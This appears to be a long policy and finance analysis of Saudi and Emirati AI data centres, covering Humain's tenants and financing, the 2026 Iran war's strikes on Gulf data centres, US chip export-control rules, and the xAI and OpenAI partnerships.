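Humain's most important prospective tenant is the unnamed American customer, whose 50 megawatts make up 60% of the October expansion. At the Vera Rubin rate, that is enough power for about 15,000 chips, worth about $750 million at the same assumed price. EconoTimes noted that Humain's announcement gave no contract value or financing terms.

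The anchor customer at Oxagon is Nebius, an Amsterdam-based company that rents out AI computing. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes a preliminary framework under which Nebius would take up to 50 of the first 100 megawatts. Nebius's ability to pay Humain depends on its own customers, so a careful lender would look at them too.

Together AI, a San Francisco company, plans to use Humain's chips and share its revenue with Humain. This is riskier for lenders than a fixed rent because the payments fall when demand does, although they can be higher when demand is strong. Humain also has agreements with Amazon's cloud division and Elon Musk's xAI.

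Aramco is probably Humain's most dependable Saudi customer. It plans to use Humain's infrastructure to extend AI across its industrial operations, and its 49% stake gives it a reason to stay. According to the joint release, Aramco has gained $11.3 billion in value from technology since 2023, much of it from AI. That is Aramco's own calculation, but an oil producer of its size clearly has work for a large computing service.

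Humain also intends to create demand with its own investments. It plans a global venture fund, which it first put at $10 billion. Amin has said the fund will back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom.

Amin's remark that all his capacity sells before deployment is hard to verify from outside. According to public reports, the two largest blocks with a reported size, the American customer's and Nebius's, were still covered only by stated intentions, not final contracts. Until the parties finalize those contracts, the 100 megawatts will not support much borrowing.

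### Electricity, cooling and fibre

The larger of the two Infra loans pays for a grid sized for up to 1 gigawatt of computing, or about $0.4 million per megawatt. The chip loan comes to nearly $12 million per megawatt, about thirty times as much, and may not cover the full price of the chips. Nexithon Technologies reads the emphasis on the grid as a bet that power connections will replace chips as the main bottleneck. A simpler explanation is that substations and transmission lines take years to build, last for decades and cost little per megawatt, so it makes sense to build them early and with more capacity than the first tenants need. Chips lose value from the day they arrive, so Humain has good reason to buy them late.

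The grid loan does not prove that Humain will fill a gigawatt, then. It keeps the option open at a low price.

The loan refers to a gigawatt of computing load, which doesn't include cooling. At the overhead ratios that Syed and colleagues use, the site would draw a total of 1.2 gigawatts if it were as efficient as the best new data centres and 1.8 gigawatts if it were as efficient as an ordinary one. The 600-megawatt difference exceeds the capacity of every data centre in Saudi Arabia in early 2026.

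Humain can cool its chips in two ways, and each has a drawback in Saudi Arabia. Evaporating water removes heat with little electricity, but fresh water is scarce and much of the kingdom's supply comes from desalination plants, which use energy. A closed loop of liquid can instead carry heat from the chips to radiators outdoors. This uses almost no water and works well when the liquid is much warmer than the outside air. On summer afternoons in Riyadh, when the temperature is often above 40°C, the liquid is not much warmer than the air, so the operator has to run chillers. MEED reports that the Oxagon site is expected to have advanced cooling and some renewable energy, but gives no efficiency figure.

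Fibre matters because many of the intended users are abroad. Oxagon has subsea cables to Europe and Africa, which MEED lists among the site's attractions, along with land already zoned for industry. Distance matters little for most inference. Light in a fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a cable route of 4,000 kilometres adds roughly 40 milliseconds to a round trip, while a model usually takes seconds to write an answer. Training is even less sensitive to distance from users. The chips must be close to each other, but the customer only needs to send the data and collect the finished model. Saudi Arabia can therefore compete for tenants in Europe on price and how soon it can supply power.

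### What the 2026 war did to Gulf data centres

The war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026, and data centres were among Iran's early targets. The Straits Times reports that Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain. But *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article published in Egypt Independent, dates the first strike on the Bahrain site to 30 April. The March date fits better with the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), which reports that drones were heading for American data centres one day after the first US and Israeli strikes.

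Iran attacked the Bahrain site again on 21 July and justified the attack by saying Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. Its Revolutionary Guards had earlier published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The United States hit an Iranian data centre in return. CNN counted at least five data centres attacked by the two sides.

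In mid-September AWS still could not restore its damaged Bahrain facility or one of its UAE zones, and customers had to move their work to other regions, as Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported. Moving is the standard response to losing a site and works for ordinary cloud services, but it works poorly for a government that built at home to keep its records under its own law, because the backup site is then in another country. A customer that relies on 50 megawatts of specialised chips in one place may not find a replacement.

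Insurance costs are "ballooning", according to Egypt Independent, and some companies cannot get cover. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh said some insurers are not comfortable with certain risks and some clients are reconsidering their projects. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA described data centres as giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, which owners can do little to protect from bombs and drones.

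Higher premiums reduce how much a site can borrow because they come out of the income that repays the loan. For the 100-megawatt example above, an extra premium of 1% of the building's value would cost $11 million a year and cut the maximum 15-year loan by about $77 million. Insuring the chips would add to that cost. Where no insurer will cover war damage, many commercial lenders will lend only if a government guarantees the debt.

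The war has also complicated the contracts. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* found in September that investment in the region was continuing but that negotiators were paying much closer attention to force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from its obligations after an event beyond its control, such as an attack. If the clause lets the tenant stop paying rent when a missile hits the building, the lender loses its income. If the tenant has to keep paying, it will want a lower rent or go elsewhere.

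The UAE is redesigning its largest project in response. Six people told Reuters that officials were revising the plan for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42, and four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. Iran had threatened the campus by name in April and published a map of its location, near an air base that hosts American troops. G42 said work was going ahead as planned, and people briefed on the project expect the first gigawatt to stay where it is, with added protection. Spreading out the rest makes it harder to destroy in one attack, but each new site needs its own power connection, cooling and guards, and training AI models across distant sites is difficult.

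OpenAI was to be the campus's first tenant and eventually take a fifth of its capacity, but in September the Wall Street Journal reported that it had still not signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress with the UAE on infrastructure. The attacks are an obvious reason for a tenant to hesitate, though neither report establishes that they are the cause.

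None of the damaged sites identified in these reports is in Saudi Arabia, and Humain told Bloomberg in September that its timetable had not changed. Oxagon is on the opposite side of the peninsula from Iran, but Riyadh, where Al-Saad would be built, is much closer. The Aramco and Infra deals both closed after the attacks, so the war has not deterred Saudi state investors, but they have national reasons to accept the risk. The $2.5 billion fund will be a better test, because its foreign investors could put the same money into a data centre in Texas or Norway.

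## How a national champion gets American chips

Even with money, tenants and electricity, Humain needs a US export licence to install advanced Nvidia or AMD chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issues these licences. Its rules have changed several times since January 2025, and some buyers have benefited much more than others. By late 2026 Humain still needed a licence, while G42 could buy the same chips without one until April 2027.

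### How American law follows a chip abroad

Many AI chips go from factories in Taiwan to their buyers without entering the United States. BIS still controls them through its foreign direct product rules. A chip made abroad falls under American export law if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment, as the makers of advanced chips do. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended these rules to more chipmaking equipment. The rule for AI chips covers shipments to any country, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote its rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

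The law also covers chips after delivery. Sending a chip from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and giving it to a new user or putting it to a new use within the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require a licence. If Humain sold surplus chips to another firm in Riyadh, it might need BIS's approval even if no American company took part in the sale.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends first on its destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 contains partners such as South Korea, India and many European states. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. AI chips need a licence to go to a country in any of these three D groups, unless it is also in A:5 or in A:6, another group of partners. Saudi Arabia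 is in D:4, as was the UAE until July 2026.

The exporter then has to check who owns the buyer. If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, the shipment needs a licence wherever it is going. A shipment to Norway, for example, would need one if the buyer were a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary, but not if it were a Norwegian firm. Some exporters doubted that this requirement still applied after the government stopped enforcing other chip rules in 2025. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the requirement predated the suspended rules and remained in force.

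BIS can also name individual companies, either to restrict them or to exempt them from a licence that buyers in their country would otherwise require. Finally, controls on end use apply even to buyers in friendly countries. For example, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will support certain weapons or military intelligence work.

### From country quotas to company deals

The Biden administration's last attempt at a worldwide system, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, and arms-embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. Most others, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, each had a default national cap of about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, with more available to companies that BIS had vetted. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced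 closed models.

The American chip industry's trade association objected that the rule put worldwide licensing and country quotas on mainstream products, whatever the size or purpose of the buyer's cluster (SIA, 2025). Its members stood to lose sales, but US allies protested too. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, as President Trump was about to visit the Gulf, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

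During that visit, American companies and Gulf governments announced a series of AI agreements. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that the UAE deal, which the two governments were still negotiating, would let the country import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies building data centres in the UAE. Those terms would have greatly increased the compute located in the UAE, but added much less to the compute owned by Emirati companies.

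The chips were slow to follow because Biden-era rules still required a licence for exports to both Gulf countries. The first approvals, in October 2025, went to American customers. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that they covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for customers including Oracle. The UAE had first agreed to make reciprocal investments in the United States, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, and G42's own application was still unresolved.

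In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised the national champions Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish, and BIS would monitor their compliance. G42 said its chips would operate inside its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance controls it had developed under BIS guidelines.

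At the 2.3 kilowatts per chip in Humain's Blackwell Ultra plan, 35,000 chips would need about 80 megawatts. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) puts the figure at 100 megawatts, enough for one large data centre in each country. The 35,000 chips are less than 6% of the 600,000 in Humain's three-year plan. It is unclear whether the licence covers the 27,000 chips Humain announced in October 2026. Most of those are Vera Rubins, which are faster than GB300s, so each would count as more than one of the 35,000 if the department counts by performance.

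Humain received some Blackwell chips in December 2025. The first Nvidia chips for the UAE's programme arrived in May 2026, a year after Trump's visit, according to *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (2026) by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

### What the UAE gained in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 and into A:5. It published the rule as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. BIS justified the change by saying that the UAE had been a Major Defense Partner since 2024, had supported the American campaign against Iran, and had invested more than $1 trillion in the United States.

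Most countries in A:5 can receive AI chips without a licence, but BIS still requires one for shipments to the UAE unless all the end users and the company that finally receives the chips are on an approved list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) therefore advises clients that the rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items". The rule mainly benefits buyers on the list.

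| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under the same rule | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | None |
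| Everyone else, including state-owned companies and government contractors | No, unless BIS adds them | No | None |

The "other sensitive goods" include some military items, satellites and nuclear power equipment, which BIS lets approved buyers receive under an exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization. A company that isn't on the list can ask BIS to add it. The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, has 30 days to decide. American companies also have to ask, including Anthropic, which was not on the July list.

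The Emirati government got better terms than G42, its national champion. A ministry's right to buy chips for its own use has no expiry date, but the ministry cannot extend that right to a state-owned company or a contractor. If G42 lost its approval, the government could still build compute, though it would need its own staff or an approved company to run it.

### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42, its cloud business, have until 6 April 2027 to become US companies. After that, their approval lapses unless BIS gives notice otherwise. They could then apply to stay on the list like any other company, and the Secretary of Commerce would decide, so missing the deadline would not necessarily end sales. The rule does not require G42 to return or switch off chips it already has.

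The rule does not define a US company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised one "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security. G42's existing American shareholders, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, do not hold a majority. Its executives have discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, which would fit that description. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 declined to comment on the talks and had made no final decision.

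A sale would be the latest of several concessions. In 2024 G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". This is a monitoring system that lets American officials check whether anyone is using G42's UAE clusters in breach of US export rules. A State Department statement quoted in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

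American ownership would free G42 from the April deadline, but its right to import chips would still depend on US policy. The eight American companies are on a list that BIS can amend, and BIS issued the July rule without a public comment period, as export law allows. The Next Web therefore goes too far when it argues that American ownership is attractive to G42 because it is the only arrangement that does not need renewing, and that it "converts a licence into a property right". As a US company, G42 would also be subject to American law, so the UAE would give up some authority over its champion in return for a more secure supply.

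The July rule drew criticism in Washington. Just Security argues that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions attached to its earlier licences, and that the limits on Chinese remote access are gone too. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary inaccurate (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). According to 商傳媒, he said that Core42 had built its safeguards with help from the US government and Microsoft, and that the UAE's improved status would not weaken them.

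Both accounts can be true, because Al Kaissi was describing what the companies do and Just Security was describing what the law requires of them. G42 has a strong incentive to keep its safeguards while it waits for a decision in April 2027. That incentive will be weaker if it secures permanent approval, and the published rule does not include the safeguards among the conditions for staying on the list.

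### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, because the hardware stayed where it was. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia chips legally and lease them to a developer in Beijing, unless its export licence forbade it.

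BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts remote access by attaching conditions to the chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate their customers and those customers' indirect owners.

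The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre operator buys chips for local customers and later leases a large block to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

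"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 / (990 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s.

At the 1.5 to 2.3 kilowatts per chip worked out earlier, these chips would need 1.1 to 1.7 megawatts. The number would be smaller still with newer chips. This limit is low compared with the 50 megawatts Humain has set aside for a single customer.

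A Chinese company can still do useful work below the threshold, such as running a model for a moderate number of users, but training a leading model would take too long. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the scale at which California's 2025 AI law starts to treat a model as a frontier model. BIS adds up the compute in data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unrelated operators, though that would suit inference much better than training.

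The new rule also addresses part of Just Security's criticism of the UAE rule. BIS made the remote-access restriction one of its end-use controls, which still apply to companies approved under the July rule. So G42 can import chips for its ordinary business without a licence but needs one to lease a large cluster to a Chinese company.

The November rule adds a separate licence requirement for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Diversion happens when a buyer passes chips on to someone who could not have bought them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. BIS warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse position in the export control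 system.

Companies that design their own AI chips also face new limits. Chip factories must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to show this when the designer is in a country to which exports of such chips require a licence. A national champion therefore cannot easily avoid American controls by designing a chip at home and having it made in Taiwan.

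The November text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". A footnote attributes the change to an executive order, and the new term covers the same kinds of chips. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

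Operators have some grounds for complaint. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about whether data centres acted legally when they served Chinese companies in the past. The 2009 and 2014 opinions support the operators. The rule is interim, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so details such as the threshold may change.

### One shipment, four buyers

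Suppose a seller receives four orders in December 2026, each for 10,000 Nvidia GB300s. Each buyer will own the chips, run them in its own data centre and serve no Chinese customers.

| Buyer | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humain, in Riyadh | Yes | Saudi Arabia is in group D:4 |
| G42, in Abu Dhabi | No, until 6 April 2027 | BIS has named G42 as an approved buyer |
| Microsoft's UAE subsidiary | No | BIS has approved Microsoft, and the approval extends to subsidiaries |
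| A Malaysian-owned cloud company, in Malaysia | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries added in November |

Humain might be able to use its November 2025 licence if enough of the 35,000 chips remained. Otherwise it would have to apply again, and BIS could attach new conditions.

Small changes in the facts would change these results. If Microsoft bought the Malaysian company, a reporting requirement would replace the licence requirement. If Microsoft instead wanted to send the same chips to Riyadh, it would need a licence, because Saudi Arabia is not one of the five countries where American firms are exempt. If a Chinese group owned the Malaysian company, even a data centre in Norway would require a licence. If any of the four buyers planned to lease half its chips to a developer in Beijing, the seller would need a licence for that order too.

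In both the UAE and Malaysia, the American company can promise its customers chips without first applying for a licence, while a local competitor has to apply or, in G42's case, work within a time limit. Over time this favours American operators, even on sites that a foreign government has paid for.

### The American AI Exports Program

BIS restricts some sales, but the US government also promotes AI exports through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. The order required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages for foreign buyers. A package combines chips, servers and cloud services with data systems, AI models, security measures and applications in fields such as education or health care. The government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The packages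 must still comply with export controls, so the programme can help a foreign buyer with finance and suppliers but does not replace a licence.

When the Commerce Department approved the chips for Humain and G42, it also promised to keep supporting exports of the American "AI technology stack" to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and other partners. Buying the complete stack would appeal to a government with money but few engineers, because one group of companies would deliver a working system. Of the four levels, however, the buyer would control the territory and perhaps own the data centre, while the chips and models would all be American.

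The programme's supporters see such lasting ties as an advantage. David Scott, chief strategy and safety officer at MGX, made the argument from the buyer's side at a Washington dinner in June 2026. He said a country wins the AI race by spreading its technology until it "becomes the incumbent technology everyone uses", with "network effects and stickiness" keeping it there, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* (2026). That stickiness gives the United States influence, but it is a disadvantage for a country trying to keep its options open.

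### The dispute over the conditions

The argument for controls is mostly about China. BIS says that large amounts of compute can help train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. If American law stops a Chinese company from buying a cluster, it makes little sense to let the company rent the same cluster in Malaysia. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited "for years" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

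In January 2026, BIS set out terms on which it could license some chips for China itself, such as Nvidia's H200, from the generation before Blackwell (Federal Register, 2026). Sellers may ship no more than half as many of a product to China and Macau as they ship to American users, an independent laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own remote customers. The policy seems intended to keep Chinese developers behind by limiting the quality and quantity of their compute rather than cutting them off completely.

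Another argument for licence conditions is security in the host country. A data centre that runs a leading American model may hold its weights, and anyone who stole them would have the model. According to Just Security, the US government has had less visibility into Gulf data centres and less legal power to require protection since the July rule. Licence conditions are one way to get both. They have also changed companies' behaviour. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and accepted American monitoring, and it probably would not have done either if it could have bought the chips freely.

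The case against relying on American chips starts with dependence on Washington. G42 is helping to build a 5-gigawatt campus that Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) says could hold 2.5 million AI processors, yet its approval lasted about nine months. Export rules that give Washington leverage over a champion also make the champion's projects harder to finance. A building may have a 15-year lease, but if its chips stay competitive for three to five years, the operator will have to replace them several times during the lease and may need American permission each time.

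Critics of export controls also argue that unreliable supply pushes buyers towards Chinese chips. This is plausible, but the Gulf cases offer little support for it so far. When Washington restricted exports to the UAE in 2023, G42 moved closer to American suppliers. Humain has adopted a Chinese model but runs its data centres on American chips. Just Security finds signs of hedging towards France, where MGX has backed a data centre linked to Mistral and Aramco has invested in the quantum computing company Pasqal. China would not necessarily be a more dependable supplier, since it has been considering export controls on its own models and chips, according to The Next Web. The pressure to buy Chinese chips may be greater in countries that lack the Gulf's money and military ties to the United States.

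Suspicions of favouritism make the UAE's position less secure. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company connected to the Trump family, months before the chip approvals. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee said the Trump administration's later decisions on the UAE raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected the implication, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway, and The Next Web notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct. Just Security says the UAE's new status could still be vulnerable if leadership changes in Washington. It also predicts that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will ask for the same treatment.

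## What foreign developers and national champions exchange

Humain and G42 get access to frontier models mainly through partnerships with American developers, since permission to buy American chips does not include a model to run on them. The developers want electricity, buildings and investment in return. Humain's largest such partnership is with Elon Musk's xAI, and G42's is with OpenAI.

### Humain and xAI

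Humain and xAI signed a framework agreement in Washington on 19 November 2025. Such agreements record the parties' intentions and usually leave prices, dates and penalties to later contracts. Under this one, the two companies will jointly design, build and operate data centres in Saudi Arabia, according to xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025). HUMAIN (2025) put the main site at 500 megawatts or more, and Musk said the first phase would be 50 megawatts (Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025)). Humain later set aside a block of the same size as that first phase for its undisclosed American customer, but this does not show that the customer is xAI.

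xAI's planned 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia depends on export licences. Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia* cites a New York Times report that doubts about Saudi access to American chips had held up the deal. At the 2.3 kilowatts per chip in Humain's Blackwell Ultra plan, 500 megawatts would power about 217,000 chips, six times the 35,000 that Washington authorised for Humain the same month.

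xAI also promised to deploy its Grok models throughout the kingdom as "a unified national AI layer" for public and private bodies, and to build Grok into Humain One, the platform on which Humain's customers run AI agents. If ministries design their procedures around Grok, replacing it will be slow and expensive. xAI published no price for this service and no commitment on how long it would last.

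Humain then put $3 billion into xAI's Series E funding round. When SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, Humain's holding became SpaceX shares, and Humain described itself as a "significant minority shareholder". The merger reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. If Humain bought its xAI shares at about that $250 billion valuation, it ended up with roughly 0.24% of the combined company. It could make a good profit on such a stake, but would have almost no say over what SpaceX does with Grok.

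The investment is large for Humain, exceeding the $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco is contributing in 2026. At $11 million per megawatt, it would have paid for about 270 megawatts of data centre buildings. Humain may get the money back. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that SpaceX filed for a stock-market listing in May 2026, and listed shares are much easier to sell than private ones.

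The merger also gave Humain a partner with many other places to build. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* cites an early draft of the listing documents, in which SpaceX put the cost of its first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. In November 2026 SpaceX announced plans to spend more than $74 billion on two data centres in Texas and Arizona (Slashdot's *SpaceX To Invest $74 Billion Into Data Center Construction Projects* (2026)). Humain is therefore unlikely to win xAI's business on construction costs, but it can offer capital, Saudi customers for Grok and perhaps an earlier power connection.

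### OpenAI and G42

Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building very large data centres. In May 2025 OpenAI and G42 announced the programme's first site outside the United States, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. It would be part of the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

Khazna, G42's data centre company, is developing the Stargate UAE site, and G42 is paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Verdict reports that OpenAI and Oracle will manage operations. On the four levels of control, the UAE has the territory and the building, while the chips, the models and the daily running of the cluster are American.

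The first 200 megawatts are nearly ready. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads Mubadala, had promised them for the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). In December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings and was starting to test their power, cooling and computers before customers arrive (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). A photo caption in Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) describes the first phase as complete, but only the buildings are finished, not the computing service. In October 2025 G42 expected the full gigawatt to take three years (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025).

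It is less clear who will use the chips. OpenAI, the intended first tenant, still had no lease in September 2026. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks about the wider campus with Google, Microsoft and three chip companies. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Microsoft, G42's biggest customer, to be first in line for new chips. OpenAI has meanwhile kept up its ties with the emirate, signing several agreements there in the autumn, including some on public-sector uses of AI, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026).

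News outlets exaggerated one benefit for Emirati residents. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the deal would give the entire population subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version. People Matters checked this against OpenAI's statement and found no such promise. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* commits only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". People in the UAE could already use ChatGPT, so it is unclear what this adds.

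Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, defended the arrangement on stage with an OpenAI executive in Malaysia. "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get," he said, according to Fortune (2025). He suggested that countries could use open models for particular purposes, such as government services, where other routes to autonomy cost too much. That reasonably describes what most governments can afford, but it is a much weaker aim than controlling a frontier model.

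### Weights, chips and the domestic share

| Term | Humain and xAI | G42 and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | At least 500 MW, starting with 50 | 1 GW, starting with 200 MW |
| Builder | Humain and xAI | Khazna (G42) |
| Operator | Humain and xAI | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Holder of the newest models' weights | xAI | OpenAI |
| Who decides what runs on the chips | Unpublished | OpenAI and Oracle, within unpublished contracts |
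| Share reserved for domestic use | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Price and length of contract | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Gulf money for the American side | $3 billion for shares in xAI | Matching investment in US data centres |

Neither OpenAI nor xAI has announced that it will hand over the weights of its best models. Some weights may still be physically in the Gulf, because a data centre can run a model only with a copy of its weights in the chips' memory. The developer can protect that copy by encrypting it and letting only its own staff manage the software. Both companies have released the weights of some less capable models, including xAI's Grok 2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can run those on their own chips under the published licences, as anyone else can.

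Joint operation gives Humain a better starting position than G42 has at Stargate UAE, at least on paper, because Humain's engineers would help run the site. But if a Saudi ministry wanted to run a Chinese open-weight model on part of the 500 megawatts and xAI objected, the outcome would depend on contract terms that neither Humain nor xAI has published. The ministry might do better to use another Humain site.

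The share of compute used at home matters most to a government that wants it for its own hospitals or universities. Under the wider agreement between Washington and Abu Dhabi, G42 was to receive a fifth of the UAE's imported chips. G42 also sells computing to foreigners, so the domestic share could be well below a fifth. OpenAI expects Stargate UAE to be able to serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. The UAE has about 11 million people, so OpenAI evidently plans a large export business.

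### Investment as a way to buy demand

A data centre developer needs tenants before it can borrow, and an investor can attract a company as a tenant by buying a stake in that company. Humain's planned venture fund can do this because it would require the companies it backs to compute or hire in the kingdom. Hancock quotes Amin as saying, "We don't do passive investments."

Suppose the fund pays *I* for shares in a start-up, which then spends *S* a year on Humain's computing for *n* years. If Humain keeps a share *m* of that spending as profit, it breaks even as long as it can eventually sell the shares for

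*V* = *I* − *m* × *S* × *n*.

If Humain invests $100 million in a developer that spends $20 million a year on Humain's computing for five years, a 30% profit margin earns Humain $30 million. It could then lose 30% on the shares and still recover its investment, ignoring interest. A fund with no data centres would lose $30 million in the same case, so Humain can afford to outbid it for the shares.

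The calculation assumes that the start-up would otherwise have rented elsewhere and that it pays the normal price. Humain gains nothing from the condition if the start-up would have come anyway, and it earns less if the start-up demands a discount because a Saudi site is less convenient. Both halves of the deal could also fail together, because a start-up that runs out of money stops paying for computing just as its shares become worthless. A careful lender would therefore give less weight to a contract with a company that pays its bills out of Humain's own investment.

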